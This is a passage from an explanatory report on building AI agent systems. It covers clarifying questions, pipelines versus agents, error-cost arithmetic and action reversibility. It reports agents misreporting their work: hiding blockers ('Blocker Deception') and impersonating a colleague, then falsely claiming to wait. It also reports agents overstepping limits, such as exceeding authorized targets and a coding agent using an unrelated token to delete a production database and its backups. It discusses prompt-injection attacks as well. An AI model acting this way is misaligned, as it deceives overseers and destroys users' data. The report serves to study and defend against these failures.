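Underspecified instructions also made results less repeatable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the highest average success on the six incomplete versions, succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases and all three times in 11.0%. One good result from a vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

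### How much does asking recover?

In both of these tests, agents decided for themselves whether to ask, and no one was there to answer. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much better conditions. Its 100 tasks came from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, was explicitly told to clarify the important details, and could question a simulated client without limit. A second model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The agent then wrote the software with no further help and passed only if the software met every acceptance test.

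GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%. The other five models scored between 39% and 55%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order of the leaders is uncertain.

Li, Wang and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models under different conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions closed between half and two thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest pass rates, but pass rates were still 26 to 32 percentage points higher when the models started with complete requirements.

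Most of the remaining loss seems to come from questions the agents never asked. Depending on the model, they had full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they chose to stop. Misunderstanding played a smaller part. When the client had fully explained a requirement, agents later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time and incompletely another 2% to 15% of the time.

When Luna and Flash could keep asking questions while they wrote the program, their scores fell to 26% and 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that new answers got mixed up with assumptions already built into the code. This explanation is a guess, and stronger models may cope better, but for now it seems wise to have an agent ask its questions before it starts making changes.

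### Which questions are worth asking?

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports, then let different models question a simulated user before a coding agent attempted the repair. The agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs with the full reports and 22.4% with the reduced ones. When GPT-5 asked the questions, an average of 5.1 per report, the agent fixed 35.6%. When a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask better questions asked an average of 3.0, the agent fixed 36.8%. With only 250 reports, the difference between those two results is too small to favor either model, but the smaller one gave the user about two fewer questions to answer.

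They rewarded the small model for asking for information that tends to matter and that users can supply. Error messages appeared to matter most, although the ranking is uncertain. A user can easily answer "Which Python version are you using?" but is unlikely to know the answer to "What is the execution order of the middleware?", even though that question may concern the real cause of the bug. When they trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly better than with no questions.

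Some questions are easy to answer but don't help an agent decide what to do. In an example from *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveler has to arrive could settle the choice, but asking which airline she prefers would only tell the agent something about her. The paper defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks, minus the expected result if it proceeds without asking. Suppose the agent would pick the right flight half the time by guessing and 95% of the time if it knew the deadline. Asking about the deadline is then worth 45 percentage points, minus the traveler's trouble in answering, and asking about the airline is worth nothing. A small model trained on this measure had the highest average score in all ten of the paper's test settings.

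Agents also differ in whether they ask their questions together or one at a time. Li, Wu and Chang found that GPT-5-Coder tended to put its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail and identified the next only after waiting for a reply. Some people prefer short questions, but someone who has left the agent to work alone would much rather answer one list than have the agent stop four times.

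### Obstacles that agents don't mention

An instruction can also turn out to be incomplete halfway through a job, when a file it mentions doesn't exist or a password no longer works. The user can't see this gap unless the agent reports it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

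Failing to report missing information is in some ways worse than guessing. If an agent summarizes a shop's complaints for March without saying that the last week's file was missing, the manager will assume the summary covers the whole month.

In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reported a new test of whether models go beyond their authorized targets when a task is very hard or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. UnderSpecBench tested older models, so its results may make current agents look worse than they are. But staying within limits on a hard task is a different skill from working out what a vague request means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted and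 often expands the job. This is one commentator's impression, but no published result for that model on these tests contradicts it.

### Which gaps to close beforehand

A developer can usually rely on an agent to ask about a missing target if the agent can see the candidates and someone who knows the answer is available. For example, a customer can answer "You bought two kettles in May. Which one arrived cracked?" in five seconds. Relying on questions is also reasonable for a missing deliverable, but less safe, because agents asked about missing goals in only a third of runs. In either case, the developer should give the agent an explicit way to ask, have it ask before it changes anything, and test whether it does. Relying on questions would have been a mistake with DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode, even for missing targets.

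Constraints have to be in place before the run starts, because an agent can't be expected to ask about a rule that nothing in the instruction suggests, and the finished work may look normal even if the agent has broken the rule. If users are short of time, Huang, Li and colleagues advise them to write down the limits first, then the result they want, then the files and records the agent will need. They haven't tested that advice, but it follows from their results. Where a tool can enforce a limit, as the refund tool does with its $100 ceiling, the developer doesn't have to rely on the agent to interpret it correctly.

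The manager should also define vague words such as "reasonable" beforehand, or give a few examples of cases already decided. The word "production" did little to slow agents down, so a developer shouldn't count on them to become careful when the stakes rise. Permanent or far-reaching actions need an approval gate, a point where the system must stop until a person or a program permits the next action.

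Whether an agent can fill a gap by asking depends on who is available to answer. The customer knows which kettle broke but not whether the shop refunds kettles after 30 days, and an agent that runs at three in the morning may have nobody to ask. For such runs, someone has to fill every important gap in advance or accept that the agent will sometimes stop before the work is done. The shop's old web form avoided missing targets by requiring an order number.

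## When the steps are known, does a fixed pipeline do better than an agent?

Suppose the kettle shop has closed the gaps in its instructions and can list every step of a refund. It can write those steps into code, or give them to an agent and trust the agent to follow them. The usual argument for code is that an agent's small errors add up over a long job.

### How errors add up

The calculation for the refund pipeline's three model calls applies to a run of any length. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step run about 61% of the time. For a fifty-step run to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

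Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, apply this rule to pipelines that mix model calls with ordinary software. The rule explains why moving steps into code helps. A date check in plain code practically never fails, so if code took over ten of the fifty steps, the success rate would rise from 61% to 67%. An agent must also decide correctly what to do next at every step.

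But the rule assumes that failures are independent, and they usually aren't. An agent reads the result of each action, so it can notice and correct some of its mistakes. If it corrected 80% of them, the success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and fifty steps would succeed about 90% of the time. Yang and Zhu's formula for repeated loops leaves out this correction. It requires every round to succeed, so a writer and a checker that are each 90% reliable would complete one round 81% of the time and three rounds only 53% of the time. The formula therefore implies that more checking always makes the work worse, although the usual reason for another round is to fix earlier errors.

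An early error can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier mistakes, and did better when the harness showed them only the most recent turns. The models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes that work, adds that larger models were no less susceptible, but that letting models reason before answering removed the effect.

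Real jobs give an agent more chances to notice that something is wrong, but it may not use them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

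These figures don't reliably measure how often agents recover, because the researchers chose only failed runs and a language model did the annotation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, reports more balanced evidence from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go badly wrong and rarely recover. These results are more uneven than the steady decline that p^n predicts.

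A pipeline can also carry an early misreading through to the end, but its developer can limit the input to each call. The call that drafts the refund email needs only the decision and the customer's name, not the record of three failed searches.

### Nineteen tasks, built both ways

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed pipelines with agents directly. Over about six weeks, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University built pipelines for 19 benchmark tasks, including medical calculations, trip planning and retail customer service. They tuned each pipeline by hand on practice cases, then tested it on cases they had held back. Some of the tools in the pipelines were ordinary code, and others were calls to a model with a narrow job and only part of the context. The team gave the same tools to an agent that chose one tool call at a time.

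The pipelines scored an average of 0.64 for correctness, against 0.56 for the agent, and cost an average of $0.70 per 100 cases, against $1.66. The pipeline was cheaper on all 19 tasks and more accurate on 12 of them. Going by the averages, each correct answer cost about 2.7 times as much from the agent as from a pipeline.

The table shows the average and seven of the tasks. The last column gives the score of a single model call with a hand-tuned prompt and no tools.

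| Task | Pipeline | Agent | Tuned single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Income tax from completed forms | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Jobs in a medical records system | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Airline fares and baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Medical scores from a formula | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
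| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Two tasks, Tax and FinQA, account for more than half of the total gap, and without them the pipelines' average lead falls from 8 points to 4. Both suit a fixed order because a tax calculation goes through the same stages for every taxpayer, and most questions about a financial report require finding the right figures and calculating with them. Being able to change the order didn't help the agent, and each extra decision gave it another chance to make a mistake.

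On FinQA the agent even did worse than a single model call with the default prompt and no tools, which scored 0.62. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent's tool calls often failed because it wrote them incorrectly or put the wrong content in them. They don't give failure rates for each task, so it isn't clear how much of the FinQA result these failures explain.

Retail service is different because the customer reveals what she wants during the conversation, and an agent can respond to each new fact. But the result is best read as a tie, because the agent's lead of 0.04 amounts to only two of the test's 54 conversations. The pipeline also wasn't very rigid, since it used a model call to choose among several versions of the procedure.

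The agent's other wins were small, at most 9 points, and came mainly on short puzzles about dates, shapes or tables. On the penguin questions, a single prompt beat both designs by a wide margin, so splitting that task up at all was probably a mistake. Known steps don't explain the whole pattern, because the pipelines also led on all three planning tasks, where the best order of work is less obvious, though they scored only 0.21 to 0.62 there.

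### Did the agent have a fair chance?

The comparison favored the pipelines because people had tuned them, while the agent worked from a default prompt based on a short description of the task. Each pipeline's code therefore contained a procedure that nobody had given the agent.

Being given a procedure seems to have mattered a lot. Single prompts averaged 0.50 when they described only the task and 0.56 when they could also suggest a procedure. With a procedure in its prompt, a single model call got 55% of the tax cases right, about as many as the pipeline, while the agent got 15%. The agent therefore probably struggled with taxes more because it didn't know the right steps than because it was free to choose them.

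In the pipelines' defense, Kumar and colleagues say that tuning an agent is slow and expensive, and that some badly planned agent experiments cost them hundreds of dollars. A team with only a week may well get further with a pipeline. Still, results from one default prompt are weak evidence about agents in general. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points depending on the harness. The tests also used only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

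In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared two designs using the same written instructions. In one, an agent received the whole procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own progress. In the other, an agent still carried out each step, but a server fixed the order, releasing each step only after receiving a report on the previous one. They ran 15,475 trials with four models on 13 kinds of business procedure, such as checking new business customers and classifying dangerous goods.

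The fixed order helped the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, which both followed the procedure and got the right answer in 67.5% of cases, up from 61.0%. The three larger models were 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than when they had the whole procedure at once. So once a capable model has the procedure, forcing it to take the steps in order doesn't seem to make it more accurate.

Having the server release the steps did make all four models less likely to skip the procedure. In the checks on new business customers, the share of correct answers that came from runs skipping most or all of the prescribed checks fell from 31–49%, depending on the model, to 0–8%. Measuring only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

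However, a run counted as following the procedure even if the agent used only half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with the fixed order than without it. They warn that the benchmark doesn't list the tools each case needs, so the stricter test isn't reliable either. The fixed order clearly stopped agents from ignoring a procedure, but it may not have stopped them from leaving out individual checks.

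Releasing steps one by one also did badly when a procedure had many branches. In video classification, accuracy backed by the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models, because an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead. A pipeline in code could have chosen the branch itself. Releasing the steps separately also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting the whole procedure in the prompt. The savings in the Carnegie Mellon experiment came from making fewer model calls, which a fixed order doesn't guarantee. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar case with Claude Opus 5, in which a single agent loop translated a set of program files for about 40% of the cost of a multi-agent workflow, although this compares only one run of each.

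### Newer models and untested pipelines

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed pipelines with agents on 650 business procedures, with 3,220 variations in the inputs and conditions. The agent did better with every model tested, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a language model also wrote the pipelines, each in a single attempt and before seeing any actual inputs, and nobody corrected them.

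The main score combines how closely a run followed the prescribed steps with whether it made the right changes in the connected systems. With reasoning switched on, Opus 5 scored 68.4% as an agent and 59.9% with its own pipelines. The gap was 15 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 points for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a stricter measure, which required both the right changes and the right final output, Opus 5 scored 55.3% as an agent and 32.3% with pipelines. But across the three models for which Liu and colleagues compared costs, agents made on average 23 times as many model calls as pipelines did.

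Some of the gap came from pipelines that didn't run. About 6% of Opus 5's pipeline runs produced nothing to score. Leaving those out would raise its main score to about 64% and cut the gap almost in half, though the procedures it failed on may have been the harder ones. Liu and colleagues also examined 641 broken pipelines that models later repaired, and found that automatic checks could have caught every one before it ran. The typical fault was a badly specified tool call or a reference to the wrong earlier result, and a developer would find most of these in the first hour of testing.

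Letting eight models revise their pipelines after trial runs raised their scores by an average of about 6 points, even on variations they hadn't tried. The Carnegie Mellon team also got good pipelines from a model by letting it test and revise them.

More importantly, Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from existing automation recipes, which are themselves fixed pipelines, by running each recipe and recording what it did. The benchmark therefore can't score a well-tested pipeline, because such a pipeline defines the right answer. A company that already had one of those recipes would gain nothing by replacing it with an agent that reproduces its results 55% of the time. *AgentOrch* is good evidence for using an agent instead of an untested pipeline, but it doesn't show that agents do better than tested pipelines.

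Even a good pipeline works only for the jobs its developer had in mind. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic design methods on a mix of programming problems, math problems and reading questions. One method settled on a single pipeline that scored 90% on the programming and 0% on everything else. A person would have noticed the problem and added a routing step. But each new kind of job then needs another branch, and at some point the steps are no longer known.

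### Code written for last year's model

The main objection to fixing steps in code is that the code often makes up for a weakness in one model that the next model may not have. Anthropic gives an example in its account of building Managed Agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The engineers called this "context anxiety" and made the harness clear the window from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the habit, so the resets were no longer useful.

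A newer model may also benefit from freedom that did not help an older one. In the BrowseComp web research test, Anthropic let its models summarize their earlier work to make room for more. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much summarizing it could do, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. A developer who tried the feature on Sonnet 4.5 and then built a pipeline without it would have missed the later gains.

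Anthropic earns money when developers hand more work to its models, so an example from elsewhere is useful. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes and tests improvements to commercial recommendation models, which decide what users see. At first, engineers fixed the order in which a language model read the sources, checked its proposal and repaired it. New research papers and new starting models kept requiring more branches in the code, so the team let an agent decide what to read and what to repair. Code still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery, and a separate model still had to approve every proposal.

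This solved one problem, but the agent could now keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen the whole investigation because of a minor comment from the reviewer. The team then restored some order to the steps by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal before dealing with whatever is preventing its approval. Yang and colleagues don't compare results from before and after the change, so the evidence that it helped is their own account of the development work.

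They did test a different decision, which type of experiment to run next. In replays of past research, letting an agent choose the type gave no consistent improvement over a fixed rotation. So although the system benefits from an agent elsewhere, a very simple script does just as well for this decision.

The rules around an agent can unintentionally hold it back. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an agent run about a hundred experiments to improve an image-recognition model. The harness kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. The agent mostly proposed small, safe changes, which they attribute mainly to this rule, since it rejects ideas that make results worse before making them better. This was a single run of one agent, but many pipelines have a similar rule.

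The code around models won't necessarily disappear. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex used to let the model largely organize its own work but has since added a planning mode and predefined roles for subagents. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that, in one theoretical setting, a model can't learn to do what a harness does for it. The proof depends on assumptions about what the model can compute, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

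It can be hard to guess which parts of a harness are still useful. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports tests that removed one component at a time from harnesses for two small models. Removing an enforced check usually made no measurable difference, while removing certain tools or a file of lessons from earlier runs clearly lowered the scores. But when the smaller model no longer had to pass a final check before finishing, the share of new tasks on which it delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

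### Steps to keep even with a perfect model

A developer can sort the steps of a pipeline by asking whether the business would still want each one if the model never made a mistake. Some steps only compensate for a weak model and would waste money with a perfect one. For example, the kettle shop might have the model read each email twice and compare the answers, or split its refund policy into five short questions because the model kept missing parts of the full text.

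Other steps are required however good the model is. The shop's owner wants an employee to approve refunds above $100 so that a person is answerable for large payments. A bank has to check who is behind a new business account, even if a model could guess correctly without checking. Liu and colleagues graded the order of steps for this reason. If a company's rules require approval before payment, a run that pays first and gets approval afterwards has broken them, even though the accounts look the same at the end.

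Anthropic's account of Managed Agents describes both kinds of protection for passwords and access keys. One is to give the agent keys that open very little. This assumes there are things the model can't do with a limited key, which could stop being true as models improve. Anthropic chose instead to keep the keys out of the environment where the model's code runs, which protects them however capable the model becomes.

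Speed and cost are also reasons to use code. Even a perfect model would be a slow and expensive way to check whether a date falls within the last 30 days. These reasons weaken only as model calls become faster and cheaper.

The categories can overlap. Suppose the shop asked the model to write a reason for each refund because this made its decisions more accurate. A year later the model decides accurately without this step, but the accountant now uses the reasons to spot faulty batches of kettles. Before removing a step that no longer seems necessary, the developer should check whether anyone uses its output.

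When a step only compensates for a weakness in the model, the developer can keep a set of old cases and run them with and without the step whenever the model changes. If the results are equally good, the developer can remove the step. A step that expresses a requirement should change only when the requirement does, and it may be worth keeping even if it makes the results somewhat less accurate. The larger models in Schabert and Peters's tests lost a few points when the server controlled the order. A bank would probably accept that loss for evidence that the identity checks took place, but a shop that wants a weekly digest of complaints has no reason to.

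## How do error costs and reversibility change the choice?

The bank and the shop can reasonably make different choices because a mistake costs the bank far more. A developer can put rough numbers on this, starting with the expected loss from one error:

ℓ = d·r + (1 − d)·L

Here d is the chance that someone catches the error in time, r is the cost of undoing it, and L is the loss if nobody catches it in time. Suppose the kettle shop starts to refund $60 to the wrong customer. If an employee catches half of such errors before the money is sent, and canceling a payment takes $4 of her time, the expected loss is 0.5 × $4 + 0.5 × $60, or $32.

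### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. The shop wants to automate complaint handling with either a pipeline or an agent. The pipeline costs $2 a case to build, which is the development cost divided by the number of cases it will ever handle. It handles 80% of cases at $0.01 each, gets 1% of those wrong, and sends the other 20% to employees at $8 each. The agent costs $0.50 a case to build and $0.30 a case to run. It handles every case and gets 4% wrong.

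| Cost per case | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Running | 0.8 × $0.01 = $0.008 | $0.30 |
| Employees | 0.2 × $8 = $1.60 | $0 |
| Errors | 0.8 × 0.01 × ℓ = 0.008ℓ | 0.04ℓ |
| Total | 3.608 + 0.008ℓ | 0.80 + 0.04ℓ |

Before counting errors, the agent costs $2.808 less per case than the pipeline. But it makes 0.032 more errors per case, so it is cheaper overall only if an error costs less than $2.808 ÷ 0.032, or about $88. If an error costs $32, as the refund error does, the agent costs $2.08 a case and the pipeline $3.86. If an error costs $500, the agent costs $20.80 a case and the pipeline $7.61.

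The break-even point depends on the development cost per case and on how often employees make mistakes. With ten times as many cases, the development cost per case would fall to a tenth, and the break-even point would fall to about $46. Even free development would lower it only to $41, because most of the pipeline's remaining cost is the employees who handle what the code doesn't cover. In the example, those employees never make mistakes. If they got 2% of their cases wrong, the break-even point would rise to about $100.

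Reversibility enters the calculation through d and r. Suppose an error costs $500 if it stands and $10 to undo. If nobody catches these errors, the pipeline is much cheaper. If the shop catches 90% of them in time, the expected loss per error falls from $500 to $59, and the agent costs $3.16 a case against the pipeline's $4.08. The agent becomes the cheaper choice once the shop catches about 84% of them, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

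### What the average leaves out

An average can obscure the risk of a rare, very expensive error. Suppose one in every thousand of the agent's errors costs $100,000. That adds $100 to ℓ, enough to make the pipeline cheaper. But with a 4% error rate, such an error would occur about once in 25,000 cases. A shop with 30 cases a week would wait an average of 16 years for one, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the risk is absent. The formula also treats one loss of $100,000 as equal to a thousand losses of $100, though a small shop might survive only the smaller losses.

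Errors also tend to cluster. A pipeline with last year's refund policy makes the same mistake in every affected case until someone notices. An agent's mistakes vary more, but a new model version or a changed tool description can cause many similar mistakes at once. Clustering matters even if the yearly error rate stays the same, say 4%, because a shop with enough cash to cover a few wrong refunds a week may not have enough to cover a year's worth in one day.

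L usually means the loss to the business that runs the system. But if the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm, so a developer who counts only refunds and staff time will choose a design that is too risky. A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells people.

### Which actions can someone undo?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom to allow for each. The examples here apply the classes to the kettle shop.

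| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing an internal note, with the old version saved | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Ordering a replacement kettle that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Removing an employee's access to the payment system | Ask every time |
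| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

Their conditions for exact restoration are that someone recorded the earlier state in full, the system already has the authority to put it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a disclosure, since the stranger still knows the address after the shop deletes it from its sent mail.

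Restoring the old state can also do new damage. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it afterwards, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later work in all eight tests. A method that removed only the agent's change kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it stopped and left the decision to a person. Similarly, a shop that restores last night's database to reverse a bad deletion will lose this morning's orders unless it has another record of them.

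Actions are often hard to classify by reversibility. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with help from an AI system and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75, and he rated 67 as less reversible than the draft did. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft in some browsers and text boxes but not in others. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A developer should try the undo on the real system before relying on it.

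### How to make an action reversible

Reversibility depends partly on how the developer builds the system. The system can hold emails in an outbox for an hour so that an employee can delete a bad one. It can hold refunds in a queue overnight, which raises d but makes honest customers wait a day for their money. The agent can change prices in a staging environment, a separate copy of the shop's system, and an employee can compare the two copies before the changes go live. When the agent deletes a record, the system can hide it for a month instead of erasing it immediately. For actions outside the shop, such as booking a courier, the developer can prepare a compensating action, such as canceling the booking for a fee.

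The last technique comes from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes how earlier researchers adapted it for agents by preparing a compensating action for each step of a job and running those actions in reverse order if the job fails. This fully undoes the job only if every compensating action fully reverses its step, and some can't. For example, a customer who receives an apology for an insulting email will still remember the email.

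*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" for a task, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the task's tools and is known before the run starts. A developer can therefore examine the tools before deciding how much freedom to give an agent. In the invented example, reducing the expected loss from an error by a dollar saves four cents a case with the agent and less than one cent with the pipeline, so protections that reduce this loss are worth five times as much to the shop if it chooses the agent.

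However, an error's reversibility is different from its severity. A slightly rude email can't be unsent but does little harm. A mistaken payment of a million dollars may be refunded in full, but only after a week in which the company can't pay its staff.

### A threshold that rises with the stakes

One way to apply these distinctions is to define a delegation envelope, the set of actions a system may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb include an action if it satisfies all four of their contracts, on meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. Since a system can rarely be sure of all four, they require the probability that all four hold to reach a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. They would let an agent draft an email but not send it, or isolate a hacked computer but not delete its data.

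They don't specify how high the threshold should be, but it can be estimated from the cost model. Suppose asking a person costs c, the person always answers correctly, and an error costs ℓ. The agent should act alone when the expected loss from acting is less than c, which means its probability of being right must exceed 1 − c/ℓ. If asking costs $2, that probability must exceed 80% for a $10 error, 99% for a $200 error, and 99.99% for a $20,000 error.

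Nobody can tell a model's 99.99% confidence from its 99.9% confidence, and a threshold at the lower figure would let through ten times as many errors. For the most serious actions, the developer should therefore require approval every time or withhold the tool. Ji and colleagues found that agents barely slow down when an instruction hints at high stakes, so the harness or the tool has to apply the threshold.

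Checking actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but never both for the same payment. Similarly, the kettle shop's limit of $100 per refund would still let an agent pay fifty refunds of $90. A daily limit on the total would prevent this.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes earlier steps into account, using records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in the data the agent read. Requiring approval before every action that changed something would have stopped 18 of 29 attack actions. Also requiring approval before an agent contacted an unapproved outside address, if it had already read data in that session, would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, this addition would have raised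 the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent that can only read may still send data out, for example by putting it in a web address.

### Are irreversible actions rare?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls by its customers' systems. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

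Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where manual checks found none, so 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a call. Some of the riskiest calls were probably safety tests, and some agents may have had a reviewer who doesn't appear in the data. The sample counts calls rather than systems, which gives extra weight to long programming jobs with hundreds of small edits. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse.

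Irreversible actions can carry most of the risk even when they make up only 0.8% of all actions. In a set of 1,000 actions, eight would be irreversible. If both kinds have a 1% error rate, and a reversible error costs $1 while an irreversible one costs $1,000, the expected losses are about $10 from the 992 reversible actions and $80 from the eight irreversible ones, which account for 89% of the total. Longer runs are also more likely to include an irreversible action. If these actions were spread evenly, a run of 50 actions would have a one in three chance of including at least one.

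People were also less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It says this is likely because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

How often agents have access to a dangerous tool differs from how often they use it. An agent might have permission to delete a database for months before it does so. In their draft labels, Waghmare and Sufi class 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible, but this share is not directly comparable with usage figures that rest on different definitions.

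### A database deleted in nine seconds

That happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. When a login credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

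The agent needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. One call to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, deleted the production database. It took nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. The call also deleted the volume's backups, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy.

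On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Monday, according to an update from Crane that Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes, so the deletion was reversible, but too late to help the firms on Saturday. A developer who estimates r should include the hours or days that recovery takes.

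Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that a deletion through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. He disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. He lists narrower kinds of token, but says the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token in this incident allowed far more than its job required.

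A clearer instruction might have prevented the deletion, but the agent would still have had to notice that the instruction applied and obey it. The agent already had instructions not to guess and not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. It quoted both when Crane asked for an explanation. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but Crane confirms that the quoted rules were consistent with Cursor's and his own. The second rule named git, the version control system, rather than storage volumes. A rule against deleting volumes, or against using tokens that nobody had given the agent, would have been clearer.

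An enforced limit would have worked regardless of what the agent concluded. A token limited to web domains would have made the call fail. A 48-hour delay, which Railway (2026) announced for the API a week after the incident, would have let Crane reverse the deletion in minutes. A scripted pipeline for the same staging job would also have prevented the accident, because it would have stopped with a credential error.

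The missing delay also put human users at risk of losing data. Eleven days earlier, another customer reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's forum, that he had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee told him in a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Claude on other people's websites

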